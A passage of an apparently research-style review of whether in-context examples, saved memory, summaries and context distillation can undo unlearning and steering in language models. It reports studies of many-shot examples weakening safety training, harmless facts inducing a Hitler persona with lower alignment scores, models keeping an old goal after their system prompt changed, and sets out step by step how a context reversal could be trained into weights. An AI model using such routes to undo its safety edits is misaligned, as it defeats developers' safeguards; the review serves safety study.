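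When the prompt supplied the answer, Gemma performed 15.5% to 100% worse than the original model after unlearning with any of the six methods. On Qwen, five of the six methods caused drops of 13.4% to 100%. In one example, the prompt stated that an author grew up in Karachi, but Gemma answered "Tokyo" after unlearning with NPO and produced meaningless fragments after RMU.

A model never trained on text about the author should be able to copy "Karachi" from the prompt, so these methods removed more than knowledge of the author. Peng and colleagues attribute the damage to how the methods suppress the forget set. NPO's penalty on an answer carries over to prompts that contain the answer, and RMU scrambles the model's representations of forgotten text even when the user supplies that text.

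Their remedy adds a third term to the usual two in the training loss:

total loss = forget term + retain term + λ·KL(new model's predictions ‖ original model's predictions)

Both sets of predictions are for prompts that contain the answer. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The new term penalizes the model for departing from its original behaviour on these prompts, while the forget term still penalizes answering from memory. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

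Peng and colleagues tried this with NPO, RMU and UNDIAL, a method that trains the model towards altered predictions for the forget set instead of penalizing the original ones. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model and method | Question alone, standard | Question alone, new term | Answer supplied, standard | Answer supplied, new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
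| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The new term greatly improves RMU's score when the answer is supplied and barely raises its score on questions alone. With NPO, the score on questions alone rose by 0.06 on both models, the largest increase Peng and colleagues allowed when choosing λ. On a second dataset, about linked sales contracts between companies, the new term raised RMU's score with the answer supplied from 0.25 to 1.00 in one test and from 0.00 to 0.80 in another.

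The near-perfect scores on the invented authors somewhat overstate how well the method works, because training with the new term uses the same kind of prompt, about the same facts, as the test. Scores fell when Peng and colleagues put the answer in longer passages or added conflicting statements, but the new term still helped considerably.

When they asked the questions without supplying the answer, they did use a control model trained only on the material to be kept. UNDIAL scored higher than this control, which suggests that it had left some of the knowledge in place. When they supplied the answer, they compared the unlearned models with the original model instead, so UNDIAL's 0.97 on Qwen could reflect both reading the answer and remembering it.

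The RMU result also affects how to interpret the earlier failures to recover knowledge with related text. If a model can't repeat an answer that is in its prompt, its failure to recall one from a hint is hardly evidence that the knowledge is gone. RMU may have done less damage in those earlier experiments, which used other models and real knowledge. Asking those models questions with the answer in the prompt would show whether they can still repeat it.

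### Privacy, copyright and misuse

Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave privacy out of their argument. Unlearning for privacy aims only to match a model that was never trained on the data. That model would also answer a question about a medical record that a patient had just pasted in, so an unlearned model can do the same and still meet the standard, but unlearning has failed if the model reveals details of the record that weren't in the prompt.

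A similar standard suits copyright, but here the supplied text can also lead the model to reproduce text it memorized in training. If a user pastes in the first chapter of a novel and asks for a summary, the model needs only the prompt to write one. If the model instead continues with the second chapter almost word for word, those words came from its weights, because a model that hadn't been trained on the novel couldn't have produced them.

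A developer trying to prevent misuse wants to prevent certain outcomes, whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. Matching a model that was never trained on the information is therefore not enough. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add only limited danger when a search tool finds the harmful information, because a person could use the tool without the model. The concern is greater when the user supplies only harmless pieces and the model works out how they fit together. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict what a model can infer from harmless knowledge, or to say who is responsible for the result.

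Filtering inputs and outputs works only if the developer controls access to the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter and fine-tune away a safeguard such as circuit breaking. For models that stay on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the model being able to use supplied information. A provider could leave a hazardous topic out of the training data, then let only trusted users connect the model to a database on that topic. This arrangement could fail with standard RMU, because the model might be unable to process what the database returned.

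## Whether many examples bring back behaviour that training suppressed

After pretraining, developers train a language model further to make it a helpful assistant. This post-training makes some behaviour rarer, such as answering in the voice of a deceitful character, but it isn't meant to remove what the model knows about such characters. If that knowledge is still there, examples in the context only have to outweigh the model's learned tendency to avoid the behaviour. This is probably the easiest case for in-context learning, which makes it a useful comparison for unlearning. If examples can't bring back suppressed behaviour, they are unlikely to restore knowledge that an edit tried to remove.

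### Telling a preference from an ability

A model may rarely show a behaviour because it prefers not to or because it has become bad at it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula that separates the two. Like Xie and colleagues, they treat examples as evidence about a hidden concept. In slightly simplified notation, the model's probability for the next example, after n examples of the same concept, is:

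p = (ρ·P^(Kn+1) + ρ′·Q^(Kn+1)) / (ρ·P^(Kn) + ρ′·Q^(Kn))

Here ρ is the prior of the concept behind the examples, and ρ′ is the prior of the alternatives. P is the probability of each correct example under the concept, and Q is its probability under the alternatives. K measures how much evidence the model draws from each example. The formula treats all examples as equally informative.

As n grows, the model settles on the right concept and p approaches P. The prior therefore determines how many examples the model needs, while P determines how well it can do in the end. Take the invented values P = 0.9, Q = 0.3 and K = 1, with a prior of 10%. Training could suppress the behaviour by lowering the prior to 0.14%, or by lowering P to 0.4:

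| Examples | Before suppression | Lower prior | Lower ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | 60% | 31% | 32% |
| 4 | 84% | 36% | 33% |
| 6 | 89% | 60% | 34% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 37% |

With no examples, suppression that lowers a model's prior is almost impossible to distinguish from suppression that lowers its ability. After ten examples, the model with the lower prior has nearly caught up, but the model with the lower ability can never exceed 40%.

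### What post-training changes

Arora and colleagues tested the formula by training small GPT-2-style models on artificial text from five equally common concepts, so the fitted priors should have been equal. They were noisy but roughly equal. The researchers also fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. Their formula had the lowest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for a power law, but it was no better than the others when fitted to whole curves.

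They then fine-tuned the models on text from only one of the five concepts. Small amounts of fine-tuning mostly moved the prior towards that concept and left the models' ability on the other four intact. Larger amounts also reduced that ability. Bigger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, did more damage. It lowered the fitted ability on all five concepts, including the preferred one, and all the formulas fitted less well as training went on. The unlearning method NPO is a version of DPO that uses only rejected outputs, so an edit made with NPO may change more than the model's preferences.

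Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. On questionnaires about unwanted personality traits, instruction tuning had lowered the model's prior probability of the unwanted behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. Researchers have also found that long runs of examples can weaken the effects of a model's safety training.

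The evidence that instruction tuning changes only the prior is weaker than the evidence from the small models. Across seven larger models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted slightly better than the Bayesian formula, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. But the split between prior and ability comes from the formula, so it is only as reliable as the formula. The questionnaires also ask for a yes or a no, which any model can produce, and it would be surprising if instruction tuning had removed a model's knowledge of which statements a narcissist would agree with.

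### Overriding the meaning of a label

Examples are less able to change a model's behaviour when they contradict something it learned in pretraining, such as the meaning of the word "positive". *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) tested this with financial sentences whose sentiment labels were swapped. Later papers describe the result differently. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites it as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) cites it as showing that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples. In the relabelled-sentiment test by Bigelow and colleagues, which used the same task, an 8-billion-parameter model did adopt the new meanings.

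Earlier work suggested that model size was decisive. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), large models followed flipped labels so well that their accuracy on the true labels fell below chance, while small models' accuracy often stayed at or above it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that even large models' predictions on flipped labels stopped improving before they became as confident as those on normal labels, although accuracy rose well above chance. This is hard to reconcile with both Bayesian formulas, in which enough examples overcome any prior above zero.

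Post-training can also make in-context examples less effective. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction tuning weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels, and further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it. In Arora and colleagues' terms, instruction tuning may have lowered K as well as the prior.

Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on up to eight examples with flipped labels and concluded that context can't override the meaning of labels at this scale. The main measure behind this conclusion is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so this share is zero whatever the models do.

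The study's other results better support the idea that examples in the prompt can change a model's answers. On the sentiment task SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label 90.4% of the time without examples. After eight examples with flipped labels, the most the experiment tested, 52.6% of its answers matched the flipped label. On news topics, which have four labels, only 20.8% of answers followed the examples.

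Other results also vary with the task. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested learned some flipped-label tasks from examples. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. They did very badly with examples alone and much better with fine-tuning.

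Published flipped-label tests don't seem to include the leading models of 2026. Newer models can read far more examples, but tests on ordinary tasks show that the extra examples often add little:

- In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples raised accuracy by about 1.8% for o3-mini and 4.7% for GPT-5-mini, while a model given extra training for this purpose gained over 15%.
- In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), gains levelled off after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, in models that accept a million.
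- In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples.

A long context window therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can accumulate enough evidence to outweigh a strong prior.

### Whether the overridden answer is still there

If examples only outweigh a preference, the model might still compute its old answer before giving the new one. Liu gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models rated "dog" above "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% after examples with both labels.

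In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu also read a provisional answer from each layer. Layers 9 to 11 favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time, but by layer 14 the figure was zero. This could mean that later layers override a correct answer, or that the middle layers favour "dog" whatever the description. The test can't distinguish between the two because every description was of a dog.

Liu considers another result incompatible with the Bayesian account. When the labels were five different nonsense words, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu reasons that a Bayesian learner should treat nonsense labels as uninformative, but they are good evidence of which words are used as labels, so a Bayesian learner could assign similar probabilities.

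### A persona from harmless facts

Training a model on narrow material can change its behaviour well beyond that material. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. It then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. In a February 2026 LessWrong post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues asked whether examples in the context could have the same effect on a frozen model.

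Researchers gave models up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about Adolf Hitler's life, each harmless and not enough to identify him by itself. They then asked the model who it was and, separately, asked it five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers to the unrelated questions for alignment from 0 to 100. The researchers asked each question 20 times for every number of pairs they tested.

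Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be Hitler half the time after about six facts and nearly always after 15. The rise followed an S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues' formula fitted well. The alignment score fell at about the same point. It fell from about 92 to 53 according to the post's summary, but to between 20 and 30 at 32 facts according to the main text. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

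Facts about US presidents led the model to answer in character 40% to 60% of the time, but up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names left its persona essentially unchanged. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples work only when they point to a character that the model had already learned well in pretraining.

Bird names in context didn't change the persona, although fine-tuning on such names did. This is evidence against treating context as a substitute for training, but it isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning may have made several passes over the data and the experiments didn't all use the same models.

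### Examples against a fine-tuned persona

Berczi and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, which is closer to undoing an edit. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts for five epochs (passes through the data), which suppressed its usual behaviour as an assistant, and then placed ordinary assistant answers in the context.

After two epochs, the fine-tuned model claimed the identity 71% of the time, and the examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment score. After five epochs it claimed the identity 99% of the time, and the examples recovered only 14%. Berczi and colleagues think that longer training fixes the persona so firmly that context no longer shifts it.

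The belief account offers a simpler explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that the examples lower the log-odds of the persona by 3 in both models. Its probability then falls from 71% to 11% in the model with the weaker persona, but only from 99% to 83% in the model with the stronger one, where a longer run of examples might still succeed. Trying many more examples on the five-epoch model would help decide between the two explanations.

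The examples also had to match the training conditions. In another version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuning had tied the persona to a formatting tag. Assistant answers with the tag cut the rate of claiming the identity from 60% to 0%, but the same kind of answers without the tag raised it to 72%. If an unlearning method suppresses knowledge only in certain kinds of text, examples in a different format might leave the suppression in place.

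### Playing a character

A model that claims to be someone else may only be playing a part. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used the same design with 15 historical personas and looked for changes inside Llama 3.3 70B. After 32 facts, the model adopted the persona's identity 50.4% of the time on average. The rate was 80% to 100% for famous people and zero for obscure ones. Five of the 15 were general types, such as a 1930s radio engineer, so some of the failures may have occurred because there was no real person to recognise.

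Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the model now represented facts differently by training a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They compared falsehoods the character would have believed with those the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether.

The facts lowered the probe's scores for both kinds of falsehood, but by 0.88 less on the probe's scale for those the character believed. This difference was still 0.67 with facts from other characters' lives and 0.33 with unrelated encyclopedia facts, so most of it had little to do with the particular person, at least in this model. In Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced this difference. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that examples change what a model says but have little effect on what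 it represents as true.

Activations change in other ways as a model adopts a persona. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), a model read statements typical of one of three personas. The researchers described its activations as a weighted average of three vectors, one per persona. By the end of the statements, the weight on the correct persona's vector averaged 0.96. But the researchers had first subtracted whatever the three personas had in common, so this figure doesn't measure how far the model had moved from its usual assistant persona.

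### Why unlearned knowledge is a harder case

These experiments support the claim that context can outweigh suppression. They don't show that context can restore knowledge that an edit destroyed, because in every successful case the model still had the relevant knowledge. Llama was trained on a great deal of text about Hitler, and its failure with obscure people suggests that facts in the prompt work less well when the model learned less about the person in training.

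Examples can also show a model that it should answer without giving it the answer. Suppose unlearning has removed one author's birthplace, and the context contains 100 correct answers about other authors' birthplaces. The examples show that the next answer should be the correct city. If nothing in the weights favours that city over others, a thousand more examples of the same kind won't help.

Some unlearned models may still resemble the suppressed ones. ELM's recovery on Zephyr-7B after general biology examples is consistent with a lower prior. For methods whose scores stayed near 25%, Arora and colleagues' formula implies that, with a low prior or a small K, the score should eventually approach the original model's as examples accumulate. A score that levels off lower would suggest lost ability, provided that the model was still responding to the questions and its context window was long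 enough for the score to level off.

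## Whether the effect lasts after the context is gone

If examples in the context bring back a behaviour that steering or unlearning suppressed in a frozen model, the behaviour disappears again in a new conversation, unless the surrounding system gives the model text from the old conversation or trains it on that text. Many deployed systems already reuse text from old conversations, and researchers are building systems that train on it.

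### What disappears when a conversation ends

As *LoopGuard* (2026) explains, the software that runs a model stores each token's attention keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In a frozen model, this cache is the only internal trace of the examples. The software normally discards it when the conversation ends, and the temporary weight update in Dherin and colleagues' identity disappears too. Fine-tuning, by contrast, leaves its changes in the weights.

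Developers can also save the cache. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) computes caches from documents in advance and loads them later. Qwen3-8B answered 84.0% of 200 test questions from a single cache, and 84.5% from separate caches joined with the correct token positions. Loading a saved cache has the same effect as reading the text again, so it could restore a reversal even when the examples are no longer in the prompt.

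A cache can also preserve steering. *VERS* (2026) points out that steered activations affect the contents of the cache, which the model uses to process every later token. Switching the vector off mid-conversation therefore doesn't return the model to its unsteered state until the software recomputes the cache.

### Long sessions

Within one session, the model's own answers can keep a behaviour going after its original cause is gone. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated share portfolio for 15 steps under a system prompt to maximize profit. They then changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions and ran ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Messages in the simulation also pushed against whichever goal was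 current, so the old answers weren't the only influence.

Another model's answers can have a similar effect. On their own, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. When they took over a transcript in which the weaker GPT-4o-mini had drifted from that goal, they drifted too. An earlier study of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025), found that the pattern of earlier behaviour mattered more than the length of the text.

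If edited models behave similarly, a reversal could outlast the examples that caused it. Suppose 50 examples lead an unlearned model to answer 20 questions correctly, and the examples then drop out of the context window. The 20 answers would still be in the context and would serve as examples for the next question.

The same process can strengthen steering, because a steered model fills the context with steered replies. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts in conversations of 20 turns, with neutral follow-up questions. They measured the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept:

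| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Their new steering method | 93% | 80% |
| Ordinary difference-of-means steering | 36% | 10% |
| System prompt, no steering | 91% | 71% |

The model had got stuck repeating itself, so the fall in the second row doesn't mean that the conversation undid the steering. With the new method, the share of replies about the concept rose from 95% to 98%, and only fluency got worse.

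Other steering methods give different results. *DIAL* (2026) steers at every token, but its effect still weakened over ten turns compared with the same requests asked separately. Training on longer conversations made the effect weaken less. In *VERS*, which steers a reasoning model away from expressing doubt, the effect was as strong in the 50th paragraph of an answer as at the start. None of these tests included a user who opposed the steering, so they don't show how long a deliberate reversal would last.

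Drift also does not always keep growing. In *Drift No More?* (2025), the difference between models' token probabilities and those of a reference model tended to level off over many turns.

### Summaries of earlier text

When a long task fills the context window, many systems ask the model for a summary, delete the old text and continue from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check which of 269 user requirements from 44 real coding sessions survived the next summary. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

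Losses add up over successive summaries because nothing restores a missing rule. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted 0.9 of them on average, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. This happened even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

A summary would probably keep a fact the user supplied more reliably than an instruction about behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues raised recovery from steering by instructing the model to stop and return to the topic, but summaries often drop instructions of this kind.

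Worked examples may lose even more of their effect when the context is summarized. With the belief account's illustrative constants, it takes 144 examples to offset steering at m = −1. If a summary kept only nine of them word for word, the probability of the behaviour would fall from 50% to about 1%. A sentence describing the missing examples might make up for some of that drop. But the edited model usually writes the summary itself, so steering could affect what it records.

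### Saved notes and retrieved documents

Some systems save notes from one conversation and place them in the context of later ones. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether saved preferences, such as impatience or a wish to save money, affected tasks where they didn't apply. These preferences led models to choose worse settings when using software tools in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. The effect appeared in all eight models.

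The influence can grow as notes accumulate. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) built office assistants and tested them for failures such as using one patient's details in a reply to another. Simply counting these failures over time would be misleading, because on a real email archive the count also rose for an assistant without memory. They therefore asked the same 40 questions after every 200 interactions, and counted a failure only if the assistant answered the same question safely without its notes.

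The failure rate on the simulated data reached roughly 30% to 50% with memory systems that searched widely through old notes, and often stayed at 10% to 20% with one that favoured recent notes. Shuffling the history didn't remove the upward trend in failures, so the content of the notes mattered more than their order. The questions came from cases that had already caused failures in a pilot run, so ordinary failure rates would be lower.

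These experiments used unedited models, but they show that notes can carry an influence on behaviour into later conversations. Notes could also make an unlearned model's brief recovery of a fact permanent. If related text leads the model to recall the fact once, and the system saves the answer, the model can retrieve it from the notes in every later conversation, even if its weights hold no trace of it.

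Retrieved documents can supply forgotten facts without any such recovery. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) gave unlearned models access to tools, and their scores on the forget set rose to 29.8 and 68.6 in the two cases it reports. These scores were close to those of the original models with the same tools. The documents reintroduce the facts, and the effect lasts as long as the documents remain available.

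In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose judging the whole system by the route that best recovers the forgotten information, whether that is the weights, saved notes or search. Their benchmark also includes a control that was never trained on that information.

### Writing context into weights

Context distillation turns the effect of a text into a lasting change in a model's weights. A teacher model reads the text and answers questions. A student, usually a copy of the same model, learns to give the same answers without seeing the text. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to store what a model has read.

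Cortex first gives the model the text and asks it to write questions for which the text would be useful. The model then answers them with the text still in its context. During training, the teacher sees the text, the question and the answer, while the student sees only the question and the answer. The student's existing weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small addition to each MLP. In one version, the MLP's output becomes:

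new output = F(x) + D[(Ux) ⊙ SiLU(Gx)]

Here x is the MLP's input and F is the original MLP. The new matrices U and G each compute a few numbers from x, and SiLU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and mostly blocks negative ones. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two sets of numbers pair by pair, and D turns the result into a vector to add. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss is:

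loss = β·KL(teacher's predictions ‖ student's predictions) + α·(mean squared difference between their activations)

The first term trains the student to predict the same next tokens as the teacher, and the second trains it to match the teacher's activations after every layer. The constants α and β weight the two terms.

Zhang and colleagues report the share of the text's benefit that remains once the text is gone. If a model scores 20% without the text, 70% with it and 60% after training, it has kept 40 of the 50 points it gained, or 80%. After they wrote 50 facts one by one into Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model kept 88.9% of the benefit, and its performance on other tasks was almost unchanged. The best of five established methods for editing facts kept 28.5%. With Cortex, two models also kept about 95% to 100% of the effect of persona instructions.

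The model answered direct questions about the stored facts correctly 95.3% of the time, but questions that required a further inference only 49.4% of the time. Later training could also disrupt earlier facts, even though the weights added for them stayed fixed. Cortex prevents most of this by rehearsing old questions. After 25 more facts, accuracy on the earlier ones fell to 40.5% without rehearsal, but was over 96% with it. A reversal stored in this way could therefore fade as the system learns other things.

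### How a temporary reversal could become training

Zhang and colleagues started from ordinary models, and no one appears to have published a test of context distillation on an unlearned model or on one with steering switched on. What it would do to an edit is therefore a prediction, but the steps are simple:

1. A conversation contains examples that outweigh the edit.
2. The system saves the conversation and later gives it to the teacher, which answers as the unedited model would.
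3. The student, without the conversation, still answers as the edited model.
4. Training reduces the difference between them, which pushes the student's weights against the edit.
5. The system deletes the conversation, but the new weights remain.

Suppose an edit has lowered a behaviour's log-odds to −4, a probability of 1.8%, and the examples raise the teacher's probability to 50%. The gradient of the KL term with respect to the student's log-odds is the student's probability minus the teacher's, or −0.48. One step with a learning rate of 2 raises the student's log-odds to about −3 and its probability to 4.6%. Further steps move the probability towards 50%, with no examples in the student's context. If the examples had no effect on the teacher, the gradient would be zero and the edit would stay as it was.

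For tasks in simulated environments, Cortex trains only on successful attempts, which could make training more likely to undo an edit. If the edit makes a model fail at a task, the system would keep only the few attempts in which context overcame the edit.

Training a steered model on opposing examples would change its weights to compensate for the vector. Suppose steering lowers a behaviour's log-odds from 0 to −4, and the training brings them back to 0 while the vector is on. If the effects add, switching the vector off would then raise the log-odds to +4, and the model would show the behaviour 98% of the time, compared with 50% before steering.

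With unlearning, the result depends on what the conversation contained. If it stated the missing fact, training would store that fact again, as it would in a model that had never learned it. If it contained only related text that lifted the suppression, training might also bring back facts the conversation didn't mention, as Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning did. Methods such as RMU might resist this for a while, because context has done little to restore what they suppress, and training can't transfer answers that the teacher model can't produce.

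Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, warn of a similar loop, in which a system retrieves a deleted fact from its notes and a later update writes it back into the weights. To avoid this, they delete the notes, and any summaries that depend only on them, before changing the weights. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) also uses an earlier version of the model as a teacher, but only on data to be kept, so the teacher never provides a training target for forgotten data.

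Removing the leftover knowledge before the system starts learning might be a more thorough defence. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a randomly initialized model to imitate an unlearned one. When fine-tuned, the new model relearned the forgotten skills, such as Korean or multiplication, much more slowly than the unlearned model did.

### Where "frozen" stops applying

Developers sometimes call a model frozen because its original weights never change, even if they train an adapter, a small set of added weights. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), for example, training changes only the adapter. Such a model isn't frozen in the sense that matters for in-context learning, because it computes its answers with both sets of weights, so the same prompt can produce a different answer after the adapter changes.

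This doesn't require training during use either. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) and *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) use a second network to turn a text into an adapter in one forward pass, with no gradient step at that point. The model then answers with different weights. Some systems, such as *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), go further and merge each chosen adapter into the running model before it reads the next piece of text.

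These arrangements differ in how easily a developer can get the edited model back:

| What the system keeps | Original weights | Weights that compute the answer | How to restore the edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, notes or a saved cache | unchanged | unchanged | leave them out of the context |
| A separate adapter | unchanged | changed | switch the adapter off |
| An adapter merged into the model | changed | changed | subtract the adapter or reload an earlier copy |
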